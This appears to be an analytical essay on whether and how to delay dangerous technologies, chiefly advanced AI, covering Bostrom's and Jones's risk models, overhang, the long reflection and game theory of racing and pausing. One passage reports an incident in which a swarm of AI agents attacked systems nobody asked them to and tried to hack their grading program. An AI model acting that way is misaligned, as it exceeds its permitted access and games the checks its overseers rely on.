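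These results depend heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Bostrom uses it because a constant yearly risk of 1 in 40 gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But it is about three times the share of people who die each year, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using 0.8 percent instead lengthens the best delay in the 20 percent case from eight months to almost eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged. Even so, much of the apparent case for hurrying comes from a simplification that makes many deaths come too early.

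Bostrom adds that people should generally wait longer if they care less about the distant future, unless life after the launch would be far better than life now. They should also wait longer if they dislike risking the years they already have. With all his refinements included, if the chance that the launch kills everyone starts at 80 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, waiting twelve and a half years is justified. The launch would then go ahead with that chance at 21 percent.

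Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his model in which safety work speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. He assumes they reduce the danger at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage is often between a few months and a few years, and it can be worth hurrying to get to that stage. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The percentages are guesses, and nobody has yet had such a system to study.

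By Bostrom's reasoning, the old and the sick should want the earliest launch, because they are the least able to wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, disagrees strongly in *full speed ahead* (2026). He calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. People also care about things that a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a slower timetable, and that some people care about future generations.

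People would also lose less by waiting if they could get the medical benefits some other way. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that medicine would, within five years and without superintelligence, slow ageing by 90 percent. Most people alive today could then expect to still be alive in 50 years, and it might make sense to postpone launching superintelligence until then. Someone who wants a long delay therefore has a strong reason to support ordinary research on ageing.

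### Wealth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger is worth accepting for greater wealth. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year people use it. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times a year's consumption of $40,000. In the model, that multiple rises as people grow richer, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk.

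When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. If each doubling of income adds as much to well-being as the one before, as is commonly assumed, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as income rises, another common assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. Under either assumption, they should never start if the AI carried a 2 percent risk for each year of use, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption.

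In Jones's second model, people take a single risk when they adopt the AI. If well-being has a ceiling, the highest acceptable risk for 10 percent growth is about 5 percent. Unlimited wealth raises it only to 7 percent. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent. Extra life doesn't lose its value the way extra money does, and it can be weighed directly against the risk of death. So the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on the hope of medical advances than on wealth.

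Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. As Jones notes, many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk. He also compares using AI with never using it. He says it may be best to delay while safety work can still lower the risk, and to use calculations like his only when it can't. Tom Houlden later added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). His first results contained a coding error. In the corrected version, some pauses were worthwhile.

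### The danger of standing still

The small model's outside risk, h, is what the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner call a state risk in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). It comes from technology people already have and lasts as long as they stay at that stage. The danger p0 is a transition risk, which comes from the step to a new technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that state risk makes stagnation deadly. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and no chance of surviving forever. They imagine repeatedly resetting the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time, and after enough resets one would presumably end in catastrophe. Moving faster shortens the time spent in dangerous stages if a safe one lies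 ahead, and otherwise catastrophe will come at any speed.

They also give a reason to expect a safe stage. As people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk then rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, which some kinds of pollution have followed in industrializing countries. In the model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.

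In their worked example, the present risk is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology for ten years would lower it by a little less. That loss is small compared with the benefit if the delay halves a 10 percent danger. The argument is much stronger against a permanent stop than against a ten-year pause.

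Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also concerns technology as a whole. They say that holding back tools for engineering germs while supporting vaccines may well reduce the risk more than changing the speed of all research. Where the danger comes from the step to a new technology, they find the effect of speed unclear. If each experiment carries a fixed danger, doing it ten years earlier or later doesn't change the risk. A delay then helps only if people can use it to make the experiment safer.

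In a 2019 discussion of an early version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they become. The model leaves out this rivalry because it has a single planner who chooses how much to spend on safety. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version made consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version largely answers his objection by making the danger depend directly on technology.

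In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high." If growth is already below that rate, slowing it further makes people both poorer and less safe. If growth is above that rate, slowing it makes people safer but poorer, so even on this argument progress can be too fast.

### If the danger grows during the delay

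The small model assumes that pT is lower than p0. If the danger rose from 10 to 12 percent during the ten years, the value of waiting would be only 0.85 even at the lowest costs in the table. Premise 2 would fail however little people minded the wait.

This could happen through an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a pause on AI during which chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can use all the improvements at once, and AI leaps ahead instead of advancing in steps. People would miss the chance to get used to weaker systems and learn from their failures. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on an ordinary home computer. Any further delay would then have to restrict almost everyone, as in the easy nukes scenario.

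The danger could also grow during a pause if other people keep working. Bostrom warns that a pause may drive research underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. The model's result depends on the danger from whoever goes first after ten years, and that may not be the careful laboratory that agreed to wait.

People who favour delay can reply that a pause could cover the ingredients as well as the final product. If chip factories slowed down, less computing power would pile up. But the same chips run hospitals, banks and weather forecasts, so slowing their production would raise c. Overhang is also a bigger problem for some technologies than for others. Computing power grows during an AI pause because many other customers want it, but people have less reason to keep improving an ingredient that is useful only for the forbidden technology.

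The extra computing power could also be used for safety instead of speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months and which normally spends half of it on making AI more capable. The laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, during which that power quadruples. It can then follow its original development schedule, exactly one year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the other seven eighths for safety research.

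In Gan's example, full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The year of safety research and the extra work that follows reduce the risk to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as he assumes. But the delay leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is far higher than the 5 to 10 percent typical in surveys of AI researchers.

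Gan's plan shows that an overhang can be useful, but only if the laboratory doesn't use it to advance faster. If the laboratory went back to spending half its computing power on capabilities after the year's wait, it would advance twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the wait. Gan assumes that the laboratory sticks to the plan. He also assumes that each step forward is equally dangerous at any speed, so his model can't measure the harm of a sudden leap, which is the main worry about overhang.

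The reply to the concern about careless rivals is to keep the delay short. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's most advanced developers stopped, and he would delay no stage of development by more than a year. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead on safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months.

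Bostrom would also pause late, once the system exists and researchers can test it. That makes good use of a short delay, but it leaves the earlier stages less protected. Gan points out that a late pause can't undo risks people have already taken.

Whether a year is enough depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In Gan's example, if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no rule can both keep the monthly risk below his limit and finish within the year allowed. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

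## What humanity would need to learn before going ahead

A delay makes a technology safer only if somebody learns something in the meantime. They could learn more about the hazard, better judgement about what is worth wanting, or how to run institutions that can act on both. A society can have plenty of one and very little of the others. In 1962, for example, the American and Soviet governments knew a great deal about nuclear explosions and still came close to a nuclear war. People who hope that time will bring wisdom often conflate these three kinds of learning.

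Knowledge of the hazard is the easiest kind to recognise. In the imagined case from 1942, the physicists needed to know whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and a reliable calculation would have ended the wait. For AI, solving the safety problem might mean having a test that shows whether a system will still follow instructions once it is able to ignore them. Researchers are a long way from such a test. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

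Better judgement is harder to recognise, because people also change their values for bad reasons. Someone who drops a belief because the police punish it has not grown wiser. A considered change is one that people make after hearing the facts and the opposing arguments, and would still defend if they learned exactly what led them to it.

An institution for deciding whether to delay a dangerous technology works if it can reach a decision that a powerful member dislikes and that member complies. Until that happens, nobody can tell whether it can constrain its members or only host their discussions.

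### What time supplies by itself

Humanity would learn very little of this just by waiting. Researchers need money and something to study. Values change without planning as old people die and young people grow up, but they can get worse as well as better. Germany was among the best-educated countries in the world when Hitler took power in 1933. Governments often build institutions only after a scare. Washington and Moscow agreed on their emergency hotline in 1963, eighteen years into the nuclear age and eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

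The main evidence that societies' moral judgment improves is the history of their moral mistakes. The philosopher William MacAskill relied on this history in two 2018 interviews, which MichaelA (2020) excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet he defended slavery as necessary for some people to have good things in life. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold beliefs that their descendants will find just as appalling.

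The end of legal slavery gives some hope that moral views improve over time, but the change was slow. Britain voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of its empire, some 2,150 years after Aristotle's death. But British campaigners organised in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade twenty years later. Those two decades of petitions, pamphlets and slave revolts achieved more than many centuries of waiting, though historians still argue over how much of the credit belongs to the moral arguments.

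People also judge the past by their current values, so almost any change that led to those values will look to them like progress. Abolition is less open to this doubt than most examples, because defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the people they enslaved.

A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, thinks good habits of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because those societies wanted to avoid conquest and catch up with European living standards. Without such pressure, the commenter thinks, societies can quickly backslide. If so, a worldwide delay that relaxed the competition between countries might also weaken their judgement. In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, Robin Hanson repeats a prediction that if competition continues for long enough, actors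 who care about the distant future and can plan for it will come to dominate. But the same competition could produce a catastrophe before then, possibly within the next ten years.

There is also a case for deliberate reflection, whether or not the passage of time helps by itself. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that anyone who denies that more reflection would improve big decisions should probably want less of it, because it would be a strange coincidence if people already did exactly the right amount. One reader replied that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so people have to keep checking their conclusions against the world. If each step is 99 percent reliable, an argument with a hundred steps has only about a 37 percent chance of getting them all right. A delay that forbids experiments therefore makes some mistakes harder to find.

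### Whether a pause in 2023 would have taught anything

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter prompted many arguments for and against it, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) surveyed in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*.

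Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down AI development "made little sense back then" because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He thinks trying to solve their safety problems was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls the models of September 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and he proposes a three-step plan to pace development and gain that time.

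The two reasons Amodei gives for this view fit his account of how people learn. One is that AI had been speeding up the research that produces better AI since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody could have studied such a swarm in 2023. Bostrom's advice to pause late, once researchers have the real system to study, rests on the same idea.

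The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. It also asked developers to work with governments on regulators, audits and liability for harm. None of this required a model that could deceive anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, thought six months was far too short. He wrote in Time magazine that making superhuman AI safe could well take thirty years or more, so on his view the research should start as soon as possible.

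Three years later, much of the institutional work had still not been done. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately. Amodei is probably right that researchers would have learned much less about the hazard in 2023 than they could now. His argument is weaker for institutions, because people can design inspections and negotiate rules without a powerful model to examine. He could reply that governments would not have done so before something had frightened them. A six-month pause might have been spent in meetings, and people who had watched it achieve nothing would have been harder to persuade to try another.

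A developer could repeat Amodei's argument every year. The models of 2028 will probably be much more useful to study than those of 2026, and the most useful model for studying a dangerous AI is the dangerous AI itself. Waiting for a better model to study makes sense only while the next one is still safe to build. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, since a pause in 2023 could have held back his own company.

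Others think a year or two is now much too little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

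Olle Häggström wants a full stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to about 50, but changed the figure to 85 after a follow-up essay in which Amodei committed Anthropic only to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. A driver in that fog should stop even if he has nothing to do while he waits, which is one possible answer to Amodei's question about 2023. Unlike fog, though, ignorance about AI will not clear by itself.

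### The long reflection

The delays discussed so far are meant to help humanity reach safety, but Toby Ord's "long reflection" would begin after humanity was already safe. In a 2019 talk, he described a strategy with three stages. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, by defusing present threats and building norms and institutions that keep new ones under control. During the long reflection, people would then take as long as they needed to compare the futures open to them. They would start working to achieve humanity's potential only after that.

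Ord thinks the reflection would need scientists, engineers, economists and political theorists as well as philosophers, because people would have to work out which futures are possible and how to bring them about. He also thinks moral philosophers have so far worked mostly on what to avoid, and know much less about what would be positively good. He sees no harm in starting now, but does not consider it the most urgent task.

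The small model from the discussion of costs shows why he puts safety first. With an outside risk of 0.2 percent a year, humanity would have about two chances in a billion of lasting 10,000 years. For a 90 percent chance, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 95,000. Then waiting would lose little for anyone who gives future generations equal weight. But someone who cares only about people alive today would see no benefit in a reflection that ended thousands of years after those people died.

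MacAskill's version also puts safety first, and says more about how people would reflect. In one interview that MichaelA excerpts, he imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. He would commit them in advance to as little as possible beyond things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as a better understanding of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. They would leave other choices open, including whether to settle other planets. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would judge those arguments, at least at first, and might hand over decisions very gradually.

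Proposed lengths for this period of reflection vary widely. EA Forum's *Long reflection* quotes Ord's "centuries (or more)", "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and "thousands or millions of years" from the writer Wei Dai. MacAskill has also suggested a million years. He defends such figures by comparing humanity to a young person choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, spending 10,000 years on reflection is like spending seven hours of an 80-year life, and spending a million years is like spending about a month.

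The longest proposed periods of reflection are hard to reconcile with Ord's own estimates. Ord uses the fossil record to estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is at most about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the risk were at that limit and people found no defence against it, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years of reflection.

AI might shorten the wait. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and agrees that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people thought. With enough AI systems doing the thinking, a few years might achieve more than people could in a thousand. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* considers a more extreme case. By the estimates he cites, a planet-sized computer would need only a millionth of a second to perform as many computations as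 all the human brains in history. But people would have to build the computer first, and could ruin the future in the process. And if people are to judge the arguments for themselves, as MacAskill wants, the reflection can go no faster than they can follow.

### A world that has to hold still

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that a long reflection would require a stifling world government. Many small choices in the same direction can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. No single decision produces such a change, so delaying one decision can't postpone it. To prevent all such changes for centuries, an authority would have to intrude on ordinary life much more than one that only prevented nuclear wars and pandemics. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021) reproduces the core of his case and the discussion that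 followed.

Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static world in which everyone discusses values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Some readers replied that humans have lived with very little change for most of their existence and often resist it today. Others thought that even endless reflection would be better than extinction. One suggested forbidding only changes that people could not reverse even in principle. Another answered that reversing a change always depends on how much people will sacrifice to undo it, and that if they will accept any sacrifice, only extinction is irreversible. This objection is strong, because a rule that forbids only extinction would leave people free to drift into almost anything else.

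The control would also have to cover things that people badly want. A reader of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* could not imagine a world that funded research on Alzheimer's disease and ageing but spent thousands of years forbidding anyone to live past 120 while philosophers considered the matter. He thought delay was more realistic for technologies that cost a lot to develop and offer individuals no obvious benefit.

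Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important actions. A ten-year delay of one technology would fit that description, so his argument does much more damage to the long reflection than to premise 2.

### Choices that come before the reflection

Stocker doubts that humanity could reach safety without first making the decisions it wanted to reflect on. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would be among the most important and least reversible political choices in history. If people made themselves more intelligent to reflect better, or extended their lives by thousands of years so that those who started the reflection could see it finish, they would have settled whether to alter human nature before anyone had discussed it properly.

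An EA Forum post concludes that keeping humanity safe and keeping its options open constantly trade off against each other, so it may make little sense to treat them as separate stages. For example, the strong policing that Bostrom considers as a remedy for black balls might keep everyone alive but leave them too frightened to say anything unusual.

The best reply to Stocker is to prefer safety measures that people can undo. An inspection agency whose powers lapse unless governments renew them leaves more open to later decision than a permanent agency. This reply is incomplete, because some dangers may require permanent measures, but it gives people a way to choose between two methods that are about equally safe.

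Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, criticizes the view behind this strategy, that careful descendants would be in a better position to decide, so the main task is to make sure there are some. He argues that if thoughtful and modest altruists end up in charge, most of the bad futures will already have been avoided. The futures to worry about are those in which something goes wrong and such people never get control. Neither survival nor a short delay guarantees that anyone will reflect. A delay helps only if the people in charge when it ends are willing to use what others have learned.

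### Disagreement without end

MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the same answer. If they didn't, he would begin to suspect that there was no correct answer. Stocker expects disagreement to last, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some good things exclude each other. Athens gave its citizens broad political participation, while Sparta required military service. Classical and Christian ideals have shaped Europe for two thousand years, but nobody has built a state that fully satisfies both.

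Stocker also doubts that more thinkers and more time would produce better philosophy, even if they might produce more mathematics. Aristotle defended slavery, on which his own society depended. If people could reach the long reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, the philosophers of that age might be just as slow to see anything wrong with it.

People who never agree might still compromise. MacAskill suggests that some parts of a future civilization could pursue art and ordinary human flourishing while others pursued pure bliss. Alternatively, each person alive could receive a share of the universe and trade it. Forethought's *Better Futures* sets out an argument against convergence and then considers what trade could achieve if only some people aim at the good. But two groups can't divide a single decision that affects everyone. If one group wants to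 launch a dangerous AI this year and the other wants it never launched, launching it in half the world would satisfy neither.

### When more waiting teaches nothing

To judge whether they know enough about the hazard, people can at least use Binder's rule and stop waiting when another year's gain in safety no longer exceeds the background risk. To apply it, they have to estimate how fast the danger is falling, and they can misread a shortage of new discoveries. Researchers may have found nearly everything that matters. They may also be stuck on a bad approach, in which case waiting longer could help if someone else tried a different one. Or they may have learned all they can from the present system and need to build a slightly more powerful one, which is an argument for pacing.

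The rule also doesn't determine what to do next. Suppose a technology's danger is 30 percent and no research will lower it. More waiting then gains nothing, but that is no reason to go ahead, because people could instead give up the technology for good. Legal rules can force them to face that choice on a set date. Without such a date, a delay can become permanent even though nobody argued for giving up the technology.

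Better judgement has no comparable rule, since people would need good judgement to tell whether theirs was good enough. Stocker wonders why people who had spent 10,000 years on a collective philosophy project would ever want to stop. Convergence could serve as a test, but people also come to agree because they have grown used to the same ideas, as Hanson fears they would. A more modest test would be whether new arguments still change informed people's minds about a particular decision. If they no longer do, another year of argument probably won't help much, though this test can't distinguish a wise population from a stubborn one.

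Institutions are easier to test because people can see whether members comply, but someone has to build them before the delay can begin. The hope of gaining wisdom during a delay is therefore partly circular, because a world able to set up a fair and reliable way of delaying technology would already have much of the wisdom it was waiting for. A less capable world might set it up badly. Von Neumann had found a similar circularity in enforcing worldwide bans.

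This circularity is less of a problem for a short delay, because deciding to wait takes less wisdom than deciding what to do. A man can tell that he is too angry to answer a letter even if he doesn't know what the right answer is. *Pacing the Frontier* makes a similarly modest request, that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, so that the option exists if people need it. Engineers and officials could try these tools on short delays that sacrifice fairly little, and correct their mistakes before a longer delay depended on them. Two companies that held back a model for a month and let inspectors check them would learn something about running a delay, even if they learned nothing new about the model. The founders of a long reflection would have much less room for error, since their institution would have to last for centuries.

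## Why one company or country cannot delay alone

A company that stops work on a dangerous technology by itself loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and one of them may finish the technology almost as soon as the company would have. According to premise 3, this is why everyone goes ahead, including people who would much rather nobody did. Whether the premise is right depends on what a company would do if it knew its rivals would wait.

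### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to launch a technology now or wait. The invented numbers below show how good the result is for one company, depending on what both choose.

| | The rival waits | The rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 4 | 1 |
| The company goes ahead | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose that if its rival delays, a company gets 5 by going ahead and 4 by delaying. If the rival goes ahead, the company gets 2 by going ahead and 1 by delaying. The company then does better by going ahead whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both go ahead and get 2, though both would have got 4 if they had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

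Going ahead alone might be worth only 3, less than the 4 each company gets if both wait, perhaps because the technology could destroy its maker along with everyone else. Each company then does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to run after a hare. Let q be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is worth 4 if the rival waits and 1 if it doesn't, an average of 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q. Going ahead is worth 3 if the rival waits and 2 if it doesn't, an average of 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Waiting is therefore better when q is above one half. Both companies will wait if each thinks the other probably will, but if each thinks the other probably won't, both will go ahead even though they would rather both wait.

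The threshold is one half only because the two possible mistakes are equally bad here. A company that waits in vain gets 1 instead of 2, and one that goes ahead needlessly gets 3 instead of 4. If waiting in vain lost the company four times as much as going ahead needlessly, it would have to be 80 percent sure that its rival would wait. Having more rivals also makes waiting harder. If one defector is enough to make waiting futile, a company with four rivals needs each of them to be about 84 percent likely to wait for the chance that all four do to reach one half. With 19 rivals, the figure is 96 percent.

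In a stag hunt, inspectors can solve the problem by showing each company that the other is waiting. The same inspectors would not help by themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that is certain its rival is waiting still gets 5 by going ahead and only 4 by waiting. To change its decision, the penalty for going ahead would have to be more than 1, or more than 2 if inspectors had only a half chance of catching it.

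Sometimes the rival can supply the penalty for cheating. Suppose the companies choose every year whether to delay, and each will go ahead for good if the other ever does. A company that cheats then gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so it does better to keep delaying if it gives each year more than a third as much weight as the year before. If cheating takes two years to detect, that threshold rises to 58 percent. The threat doesn't work when the first to finish wins outright, because the winner faces no later losses.

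Companies may also have different payoffs. Suppose a start-up would get a payoff of 5 by going ahead alone, and an established company would get only 3. The start-up will go ahead, and the established company will too because it expects this.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several actors can take a step alone, somebody takes it too often, even if the actors aren't rivals and care only about the common good. This happens because the most optimistic actor's judgement decides the outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In 1859 the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their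 descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.05, this is about 0.23 for five actors and 0.64 for twenty. The risk is this high even if no actor is greedy or especially careless and each judges correctly 95 percent of the time.

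The formula assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities will often be wrong together, which weakens the curse. If all twenty always reached the same judgement, the chance would stay at 0.05.

One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the actors to share their data and reasoning. But the actors may not know who the others are, the data may be dangerous, and people often still disagree after a full discussion.

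Another approach is for each actor to distrust its own optimism, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, where the winner is usually whoever overestimated the prize most. An actor's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else has declined, so each actor should judge the step as if it knew the others had declined. In one example, an actor on its own should take any step whose estimated value is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, an estimate of at least 1, which is as large as the typical error in the estimates.

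The last remedy is for each actor to go along with the group even while disagreeing with it. The actors could obey existing laws, hold a vote, or at least imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would lower the chance of a mistake among five actors from 0.23 to 0.05. A majority vote would lower it to about 0.001, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake.

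Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those able to take the step can vote, anyone who thought it a bad idea and never developed the ability has no say. A country might also want to vote but intend to go ahead even if it loses. National laws don't settle the matter either, because the country with the most favourable view of the step will permit it, so the same curse applies among countries.

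The curse also applies when any one actor can block a good step. If all twenty must consent, and each has a 0.05 chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 0.64. A delay that could end only by unanimous consent would therefore tend to last too long.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars were often too deferential, whereas science now rewards being first. The objection is also weaker when nobody can correct the harm, since a society might not survive even one maverick who releases a dangerous germ.

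### The race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care. The team with the highest score finishes first, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the team's level of care.

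A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of n teams will choose a care level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Teams take less care when there are more of them, because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway and so risks little by making its own victory more dangerous.

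With e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, which makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a later study of such races, cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of an industry's resources towards speed.

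In this model, knowing more about rivals raises the risk of disaster because the leading team can work out exactly how much safety to sacrifice. If it is 0.3 ahead and enmity, e, is 1, it chooses a care level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk. Reducing enmity lowers the risk a lot. For five teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, and with μ at 2, halving e cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

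Secrecy has the opposite effect in a newer model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Its two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, and each sees the other's progress only when the other deploys an AI model. The longer a firm can go without deploying, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to cheat on a joint slowdown. The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of care once and can't respond to cheating, so they can use what they know about their rivals only to race more effectively. Openness is therefore most useful to companies that are already trying to hold back together.

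### Whether it is really a race

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks people should work out the payoffs before assuming, as many do, that AI developers are in an arms race. In her example of a simple arms race, building weapons costs 1 and a country that builds them alone takes 10 from its neighbour, so both countries build. But if building AI were certain to destroy everyone, a rival's project would give nobody a reason to start their own.

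In Grace's intermediate case, if one or both players build, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed, which is worth −10 to each player. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if neither builds, so a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too. But if the other player builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10. This is a demanding stag hunt, because holding back makes sense only for a player who is at least 80 percent sure that the other will too.

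With these payoffs, the players face a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, nobody should build. AI researchers typically give estimates of 5 to 10 percent in surveys, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. But Grace made up the payoffs, and points out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the value of the research. If extinction were ten times as bad as conquest, the dilemma would become a stag hunt at about an 8 percent chance of destruction.

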